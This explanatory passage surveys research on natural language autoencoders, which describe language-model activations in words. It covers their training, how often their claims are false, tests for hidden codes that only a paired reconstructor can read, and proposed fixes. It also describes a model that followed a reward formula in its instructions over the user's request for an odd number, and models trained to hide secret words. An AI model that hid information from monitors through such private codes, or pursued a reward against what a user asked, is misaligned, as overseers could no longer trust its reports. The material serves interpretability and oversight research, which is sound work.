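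In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. The description was five paragraphs long and covered the playful style, the pattern of the joke and the likely next words. It also quoted a line about a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

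Descriptions from the open-model NLAs usually have three paragraphs. The first two cover the wider context and the last covers the token itself, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). Lin and Chanin, who host a public demonstration of these NLAs, also gave a verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation. The verbalizer sometimes produced a passable name for the feature, but they call the trial "super unscientific" and can't explain why it works.

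### Scoring a reconstruction

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The software first rescales both vectors to length 1, so the loss depends only on their directions. To make the result easier to interpret, researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

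FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to it is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40. The loss is the average of these errors, 0.24, and the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

The reconstructions therefore remove about half of the error from guessing the average, but this varies from 84% for the first activation to only 20% for the second. An FVE measures an NLA's performance over many activations, so the description of any one decision can be much worse than you would expect from the FVE.

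### How the two models learn

In each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and both models learn from the result. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as the input and the original activation as the target. A small adjustment to its weights reduces the error.

The verbalizer can't learn in the same way, because it affects the loss only through the words it chooses, and you can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure how the error responds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer generates descriptions and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the negative squared error, −‖h − ĥ‖², computed with the reconstructor held fixed within each step.

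The open-model NLAs were trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of the kettle activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average error is 0.4, so training makes the first description less likely and the last one more likely. The errors of the other two equal the average, so those descriptions have little effect.

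### Why training starts from summaries

This reward does not require descriptions to be readable. An unmodified copy of the target model has also never received a mid-network activation in place of an embedding, so it responds with nonsense. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from such copies, some runs ended in text too garbled for a person to read. The FVE still rose because the reconstructor had learned to use that text.

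Training now begins with supervised learning on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes a passage of text up to a random point, and the activation at the last token before that point is saved. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

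Claude never receives the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt it to guess which four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what that model must be "thinking about". They admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. About 95% of the text they use resembles pretraining data, such as web pages, partly because such text contains no assistant whose thoughts Claude might second-guess. Claude's summaries have short paragraphs and topic headings, and this style persists through the rest of training.

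Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested what else persists. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B reliably ended its descriptions with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. It took longer to remove praise of Carthage that Claude had written into the summaries, but after 200 iterations only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city.

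Descriptions in this experiment were limited to 150 tokens, so every token about Carthage took space from something that could help the reconstructor. This pressure removes irrelevant additions, but it doesn't directly remove plausible guesses that correlate with certain activations, because the reconstructor can use those guesses.

A second safeguard, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, keeps the verbalizer's language close to that of the warm start. For each next token, it compares the probabilities p from the current verbalizer with the probabilities q from the warm-started version:

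penalty = β Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the verbalizer assigns a probability of 1 to a token that previously had a probability of 0.5, the sum is log 2, or about 0.7. If the token's earlier probability was 0.001, the sum is about 6.9. Strings of improbable tokens therefore incur a large penalty, and the verbalizer will use them only if they improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh it.

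### What improves during training

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps would add about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The Hugging Face model card for a released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists an FVE of 0.752 on training data that was half chat and half web text.

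To check whether the descriptions also became more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should encode. In one, the target model read about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square always marked the right answer or always marked a wrong one, and the test checked whether the description revealed which. Scores on all five tests rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

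Some of the gains were small. Accuracy for Opus 4.6 on the classification test rose from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already supplied nearly all of the ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the information missing from the descriptions may not be in the activation or may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing NLAs with each other. The FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs across target models, since the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tests.

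*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and used a stricter comparison. The description of "Alice lent Bob a book" should help a judge model answer that Alice lent the book, but the description of "Bob lent Alice a book" should not, although it covers the same topic. At the warm start, the correct answer was typically about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between about 3 and 11, depending on the model. The descriptions had therefore gained details specific to the text, beyond its general topic.

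Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw writing quality decline steadily over the same period, and Lek and colleagues' judge flagged more unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages as the FVE rose. In one description, a Qwen verbalizer gave three different names as one person's real name. The reward doesn't penalize this, because three wrong names may still help the reconstructor represent a passage about somebody's real name. False claims also became more common in these reruns, though not in the NLAs for Claude.

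One cause of the poor writing, a logarithm applied to the reward, may be avoidable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm to limit the effect of a few unusually large errors, but it no longer serves that purpose because they now rescale every activation to the same length. In informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on some tests were slightly lower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

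They also tested Bauer and colleagues' hope that an NLA would be a good starting point for an activation oracle. They trained Opus 4.6 verbalizers on the LatentQA questions, and the resulting oracles all did better than one that started from the plain model. But more reconstruction training did not reliably help, and the warm-started verbalizer sometimes did better than later versions. Oracles that had first learned to recite the text before an activation were often as good, and were simpler and took less compute to train, though some of them ignored the question about hints and recited the text instead. For now, an NLA seems more useful for its own descriptions than as preparation for an oracle.

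### Tests for a hidden code

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could develop a code, as a selector and classifier can. The description might read normally even as its punctuation, word choice or order carried information that only the reconstructor could use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the form of descriptions while preserving their meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the result to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. If the exact wording or order had carried much of the information, the FVE should have fallen sharply.

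Rewriting the description to make it coherent did lower the FVE substantially, as did shortening it to two or three sentences. Both edits remove content as well as changing the form, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code. However, the coherent version mainly left out claims that contradicted each other, so those claims seem to have helped the reconstructor. Tidying the text into a readable rationale therefore discards part of what made it score well.

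Paraphrasing would also miss a code based on meaning. Suppose the verbalizer described every late request as early and every early request as late, and the reconstructor learned to switch them back. Replacing "early" with "well within the deadline" would not affect the reconstruction, but both wordings would mislead a person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabeling if the reconstructor undoes it. The warm start and the KL penalty make a complete switch unlikely, since both models begin with ordinary English, but smaller shifts in meaning could still occur.

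Denamganaï looked for these shifts by replacing the reconstructor with one from another family of NLAs, which had never trained with the verbalizer. The reconstructor had to use a description to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the verbalizer's own, which gave no sign of private conventions. But neither did very well, so a difference would have been hard to detect. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better when the accounts appeared in their original wording, which suggests that the two had developed some private conventions.

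A verbalizer can also score well by copying the input, which gives the reconstructor nearly everything it needs to recompute the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and use activations from longer texts, so the verbalizer can't copy the whole input. The descriptions still sometimes quote whole sentences from it.

### Using more layers and earlier positions

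An activation from one layer and one position may not contain what an investigator is looking for. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer more information. Their standard NLA for Qwen3-8B reads layer 24. Their training run used 500 iterations, each with eight descriptions per activation for 256 activations, or about a million descriptions in total.

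They used versions of Qwen that had learned to hide a secret word. For six of the words, including "moon" and "snow", the standard verbalizer was more likely to reveal the word when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had been trained only on activations from layer 24. They therefore built a multilayer NLA whose verbalizer receives 28 activations from the same position, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still reproduces only the layer 24 activation, because adding other layers to its task brought no clear benefit.

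The multilayer version was better than the standard version at revealing the six words. It was also better at naming a concept the researchers had added to the activations at layer 12, which is less surprising because its input included the layers just after that one. It did about as well or better on the other tests.

Another change adds a summary of earlier positions. At position t, the NLA computes a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions s:

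z(t) = Σ wₛ · V h(s), where wₛ ∝ exp(τ · cos(h(t), K h(s)))

K and V are learned matrices, and τ is a learned number that controls how concentrated the weights are. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose only two earlier positions exist, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, and τ is 5. The weights are then about 0.98 and 0.02, so nearly all of z(t) comes from the first position. For the refund model, z(t) could include information from the activation at "30 days" in the instructions when the verbalizer describes the end of the customer's message.

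The summary made descriptions better at revealing when a book was written, for which the evidence is spread through the text, but it made little difference on the other tests. Bazzani and Mossing's final version combines both changes with a short training phase that rewards true claims, and it beat the standard NLA on most of their tests.

They also tried giving the verbalizer 12 neighboring activations directly. This helped with dating books too, but it encouraged copying. The longest run of words that a description shared with the input averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8. Most of the NLA's score could therefore have come from copying, though its results on the other tests were not clearly worse.

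### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on their tests across 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the NLA. In the first 100 iterations, scores improved sharply on every test. Over the next 400, the reconstruction kept improving, but the test scores diverged. For most of training, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and added concepts. They got worse at dating books and at naming a technique, such as Vieta's formula, that the model might have used to solve a math problem. How well they revealed a blogger's age, or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, changed little after the first 100 iterations.

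Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information about age and hints may be missing from the activations, since neither longer training nor a better NLA helped. This explains the declines less well, because earlier descriptions contained the information. A description has limited space, so training may replace details that help an investigator with ones that contribute more to the reconstruction. The steady gains on secret words suggest that some information helps the reconstruction but takes a long time to learn.

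A description can also add information without increasing the reward. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so their average is still (0, 0). Any single guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gains nothing by providing it.

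An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy version could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies which one it was, so including that word now earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing defects than the standard method. An NLA's FVE is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop. Someone who needs descriptions for a particular purpose has to test them for that purpose during training.

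### Describing the difference between two models

Companies often train an existing model further, and an investigator may want to know what changed. One approach, also used with the oracles, is to describe the difference between the model's activations before and after this training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) examines whether NLAs can do this, even though they were trained only on complete activations.

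The researchers first tested word analogies within one model at a time. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 such combinations, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the right word. They almost never named the subtracted word, although it was closely related to one of the added words. Association with one added word doesn't fully explain the result, because even when descriptions of the third word alone ("woman" in this example) never mentioned the answer, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combination did.

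An NLA must also work on activations from the changed model. When a model had only light further training, its original NLA usually worked about as well as before. For Qwen2.5-7B, the FVE rose by 0.08 to 0.12 on models trained to hide a secret word. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the secret, but it had started high enough to remain comparable to Qwen's. The NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, so heavily modified models probably need their own NLAs.

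Descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the models that hid one. The best positions were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so these differences are the same whatever the user writes, and an investigator can look for a change without guessing which question would bring it out. The investigator still has to compare results across models, because the descriptions often included "book" even for models hiding other words.

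NLAs did less well on three models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An agent again guessed the training from the descriptions, and its guesses averaged 2.67 out of 5 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a "blog-style article tone", and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent treated the repeated opening as the main finding. These openings probably come from the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start.

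Further training on differences helped considerably for Qwen2.5-7B but less for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers kept the reconstruction reward and added a bonus when a description named the secret word or the answer to an analogy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions naming the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven models that the NLA had not trained on. In most cases, the descriptions mentioned other models' secrets less than 2% of the time, so the NLA hadn't simply learned to list likely words. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the secret rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

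The bonus requires examples with known answers, so NLAs lose part of their original advantage. The bonus also made Qwen's NLA name the secret more often but use words such as "hint" and "secret" less often. Those words would have shown an investigator that the model was hiding something.

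## Does accurate reconstruction show that a description is true?

An NLA's training rewards a description when the reconstructor can use it to recover the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is correct, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while making false claims about what the activation does. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did that night may still describe him well enough for the police to find him.

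### Identifying an activation and describing it

In the paper's main example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description lists these words and adds the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would make the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new words shift it.

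The kettle example has the same problem. Suppose the activation encodes both lateness and casual writing, but only the casual writing causes the refusal. The description "a late refund request in casual language" might give a squared error of 0.30. Adding either "the model is refusing because the request is late" or "the model is refusing because of the casual language" might lower the error to 0.29. Only the second is true, but both receive the same reward.

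Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that accurate reconstruction shows a description is true. They point out that nothing in the training objective requires a description to have "any semantic relation" to the activation. They do claim that descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, mostly agreed with SAE features and helped in audits. They advise people to read descriptions for themes, treat the results as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, as they did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld object more to Anthropic's announcement, which presented the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and to the press coverage that followed.

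Editing a description can change what the model does, which might seem to count against their argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the "rabbit" couplet. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

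In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The result is fragile, and the original behavior did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

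Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter, because each word points to a different region of activation space and those regions affect behavior. But the original activation could have been a belief about rewards or simply a representation of the instructions, and either would respond the same way to this steering. The evidence also came from the model's behavior after steering. A word that pointed to the same region but described it wrongly would have scored equally well on reconstruction.

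### How many of the claims are true?

A description's claims about the input text are easy to check, but nobody can look up what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the descriptions into claims and compare them with the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, a claim might describe a theme (the records of the Joseon dynasty), name an entity (a historical figure called Jungjong) or give a detail such as a quotation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports accuracies of 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

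Most false claims were related to the text. One description of a passage about Korean history mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source on the subject that the passage didn't cite. An investigator reading that description could therefore be fairly confident that the passage is about Korean history, but should not rely on the names in the description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last 10 tokens of each text and counted how often the claims about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, but checking for repetition can't catch an error that the verbalizer makes consistently, such as one it learned from Claude's summaries.

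They also tested whether reconstruction error could be used to distinguish true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, so they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

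Šekrst and Geld think this pattern fits their argument. A false claim on the right subject still improves the reconstruction by moving it toward the right region. True claims do better on average because they tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs trained, although further training might be expected to make descriptions more accurate if true claims help reconstruction more. The results are worse for open models. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for such models and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the checkable claims. In the NLAs they trained, an index combining false claims and writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. Quantities that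 both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims.

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest error rate, at 92.6%. Yet a judge model given only its descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 98% of the time. A mostly false description can therefore still identify a passage, though knowing the topic may often be enough for this test.

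### An NLA trained on false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested the argument more directly by changing the summaries used in the warm start. They told Claude to work out what a language model would use to predict the next words, and then to write related nonsense in which every statement was false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It still correctly quoted the passage's last word, "wheat".

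After the warm start, the NLA trained on nonsense had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. Reinforcement learning nearly closed this gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. A judge model rated 99.3% of the nonsense-trained NLA's claims as false. During reinforcement learning, the share of the normal NLA's claims rated true fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, the few true parts may be enough for accurate reconstruction, especially the last paragraph, which describes the final token. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraph of each normal summary reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. For example, if Claude tended to describe Latin American crafts as Portuguese, "Portuguese" would be a reliable sign of a text about Latin America.

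The experiment shows that an NLA can have a high FVE even when almost all of its claims are false, though it used one small model and only 20,000 documents, and it started the NLA in a way nobody would choose in practice. Comparisons between NLAs also suggest that a higher FVE doesn't mean more accurate claims. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the normal Qwen NLA (0.61), but its claims were true far more often.

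### Flipping one claim at a time

A description can score well even if the reconstructor ignores most of its claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much each claim affects the reconstruction by replacing it with a false or different one and rerunning the reconstructor. The audit covered the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

It scores reconstructions by the cosine between the reconstructed activation ĥ and the original h, after centering, and rescales the result so that chance is 0 and a perfect copy is 1:

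score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine when reconstructions are compared with the wrong activations. The grounding of a claim is the amount by which the score drops when the claim is flipped:

grounding = score(original description) − score(description with the claim flipped)

Suppose a description of the kettle activation includes "the customer bought the kettle 45 days ago". The cosine is 0.84 and the floor is 0.20, so the score is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. Changing "45" to "12" lowers the cosine to 0.82 and the score to 0.62/0.80 = 0.775. The claim's grounding is the difference, 0.025, so it counts as grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

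The released NLA's average score was 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 32 (2.1%) were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, meaning that they made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing the description lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject matter.

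This test depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model produced valid edits only 68.4% of the time and often also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. Dingeto used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time, and filtered out the invalid ones. Random variation was smaller than the lowest threshold in most cases.

Dingeto calls the 2% figure a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, the score recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, but this is only a rough guide because the control used a different procedure. Flipping one claim can also have little effect because the same information appears elsewhere in the description,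 just as deleting one of two positive phrases from a review may leave the classifier's confidence unchanged.

Dingeto puts more weight on a comparison that doesn't depend on flipping. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from single activations with roughly 6% accuracy, compared with roughly 18% for the gist. Many of the specifics therefore seem to be missing from the activation, at least in a form that simple probes can read, and a verbalizer that supplies them anyway is confabulating.

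The audit covered only one NLA, which Lek and colleagues found to be the least accurate of the four released for open models. The 2% figure may be much too low for larger ones. Still, an investigator can't infer from a score of 0.84 that any particular claim in a description contributed to it.

### Private codes

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto looked for such claims in a synthetic setting where the true content of every activation was known. Dingeto trained small language models from scratch on stories made from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA described an activation taken after the first three slots but before the last two, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending.

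In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The NLA described Mia at a market with a mirror, who went on to paint and found a shell. The description scored 0.94. Flipping each word gave these results:

| Word in the description | True word | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
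| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. Dingeto calls this a private code. The verbalizer might, for instance, write "mirror" whenever the activation encodes a compass, and the reconstructor would learn to translate it back. The story had not yet mentioned any activity, so the word "paint" must have carried some other information about the activation.

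All five runs with standard training developed codes. In the affected slots, the share of grounded words was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true words.

To check that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. The share of grounded words in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. A reconstructor trained on differently worded sentences gave nearly the same results.

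Paraphrasing would have missed these codes because they depend on meaning, which paraphrasing preserves. But they come from a toy setting with a few dozen possible words, and it isn't clear how common they are in ordinary NLAs. Dingeto attributes the released NLA's ungrounded claims to missing information and does not report the same swap for it. Denamganaï's similar test on ordinary NLAs found signs of private conventions for one model but not for another.

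### Rewarding true claims

The most obvious remedy is to add truth to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 iterations of training, after 500 iterations of reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.8 received the text up to the activation, four continuations of it and a group of descriptions, and gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The new reward was

reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

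with β = 0.0213. A description scoring 9 therefore gained 0.0213, one scoring 5 gained nothing, and one scoring 1 lost 0.0213. These amounts look small, but they accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

The extra phase substantially improved the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text. The NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but showed no other meaningful decline. Training also took more compute, because each update needed a strong language model to read the source text and grade the descriptions.

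Bazzani and Mossing had first tried penalizing false claims throughout training, which also reduced false claims, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. For a notice about an event held by Cornell's Korean language program, the standard NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA supervised throughout training described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language", likely at a university. This is more accurate but omits nearly everything that would distinguish the notice from similar ones. With the short phase, a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

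The reward doesn't help with the claims that matter most for a rationale, those about the model's inner state. Under its instructions, the judge neither rewards nor penalizes these claims, because it can't check them. It would ignore "The model is refusing because the request is late", for example, unless it treated the claim as a prediction about the text. Lek and colleagues also raise the concern that supervision from the source text would draw descriptions away from what can be read from activations alone. A verbalizer that guesses the text well would earn the reward even if its guesses went beyond the activation.

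### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor removes noise from an activation, and it learns which activations are compatible with a description and how likely each one is. Flow-NLA can therefore reward details that don't change the best single guess.

Training mixes the activation *x*, after a fixed rescaling, with random noise ε:

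noisy activation = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

When a is close to 1, the mixture is nearly all activation, and the description adds little. When a is close to 0, it is nearly all noise, and the reconstructor can do little better than guess the average. The description helps most in between. The reconstructor predicts the noise, and the verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error of that prediction, added up across noise levels:

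reward = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8 to 8

This weighting makes the reward part of a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description. In the earlier example with four equally likely directions, the word "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, or 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models, using the same judges:

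| Target model | Method | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy on 12 questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
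| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer false claims without losing much useful information, though they were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer or refuse a request. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the rise in false claims that standard training caused after the warm start. Flow-NLA kept the rate near or below its level at that point. More than 60% of checkable claims were still false or unsupported on every model.

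The method is also harder to train. The distribution of activations that fit a description shifts whenever the verbalizer changes, so Lek and colleagues had to score descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors. An earlier version of the reward failed because the reconstructor's samples became too similar to one another. Each run used eight GH200 chips. The researchers caution that some differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward. They also caution that the reward doesn't guarantee that a description makes true claims about the text or is faithful to the model's computation.

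### Training the target model

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but the share of grounded claims in the audit stayed at about 2%, because the verbalizer had learned to raise its score by merging and rearranging sentences. Another attempt trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which erased information the reconstructions had left out.

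The remedy that worked, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen information easy to read. While the model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers try to read the chosen content from its activations, and the model shares responsibility for their errors:

total loss = text prediction loss + w × classifier loss

For the refund model, a company might choose the concepts *late request* and *damaged goods*. RECAP only makes sure that a probe can find these concepts. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it doesn't force the decision to pass through them.

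In the synthetic stories, fresh probes could then read the chosen content perfectly, and new NLAs described it correctly almost every time. In one example, Mia was in the forest with a compass, and flipping any of these three facts lowered the score by about 0.33. No run developed a private code. Prediction loss increased by 0.001 nats.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, fresh probes detected whether a word was present in the text with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The words that new NLAs named were present 44% of the time, up from 6%. But 78% of the named words were grounded at the lowest threshold, so the reconstructor still relied on many false ones.

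For 64 words, the model's loss rose by 0.010 nats per token, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1% and was within the margin of error. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13% to 18%. RECAP also has to continue throughout training. When Dingeto removed the classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 training steps, though using them on every tenth step preserved much of it.

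Since the probes did better than the NLA, Dingeto suggests letting the NLA propose claims and the probes check them. This worked with the RECAP probe even when an adversary replaced a true word in a description with the false word that gave the best reconstruction score. These replacements lowered the score by only 0.022 on average, compared with 0.173 for random ones, so the score was almost useless for detecting them. The RECAP probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. For words outside the chosen set, RECAP gave no advantage.

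Factuality rewards and Flow-NLA can be applied to a model already in use, whereas RECAP requires training the model itself and deciding in advance what an investigator will want to know. But RECAP lets investigators check some claims without the text or the verbalizer. It does not show that the model uses the information. In Dingeto's tests, changing the chosen content in the activation barely affected the model's behavior.

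### Checking claims about the model's reasons

All three remedies address what a text contains or an activation encodes. Šekrst and Geld want a separate check for claims about what an activation does. They propose reporting these claims in their own field, marked as hypotheses until someone tests them. They would also publish the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for uncheckable ones. The true rate could be lower than that estimate, however, if a verbalizer is more accurate about uncheckable claims.

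The proposed test starts by editing the claim, for example by changing "because the request is late" to "because the writing is casual". If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score provides no support for the original claim. If it does change, the investigator can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the "mouse" experiment, and see whether the model's decision changes as the claim predicts.

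This would make intervention easier, because the edited description supplies the steering vector. A failed test would be hard to interpret, since even the successful rhyme edit worked only about half the time. A successful test would also be inconclusive, because steering the refund model toward "the request is on time" might make it approve the refund even if lateness had played no part in the original refusal, just as adding those words to the prompt might.

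## Do the descriptions tell an investigator more than the text does?

An investigator who has an activation usually also has the text that produced it. Suppose a reader describes the kettle activation as "a late refund request in casual language". The description is true, but anyone could write it after reading the customer's message and the 30-day rule. The most important control is therefore to give an ordinary language model the text without the activations, ask it the same questions, and see whether it does as well as the reader.

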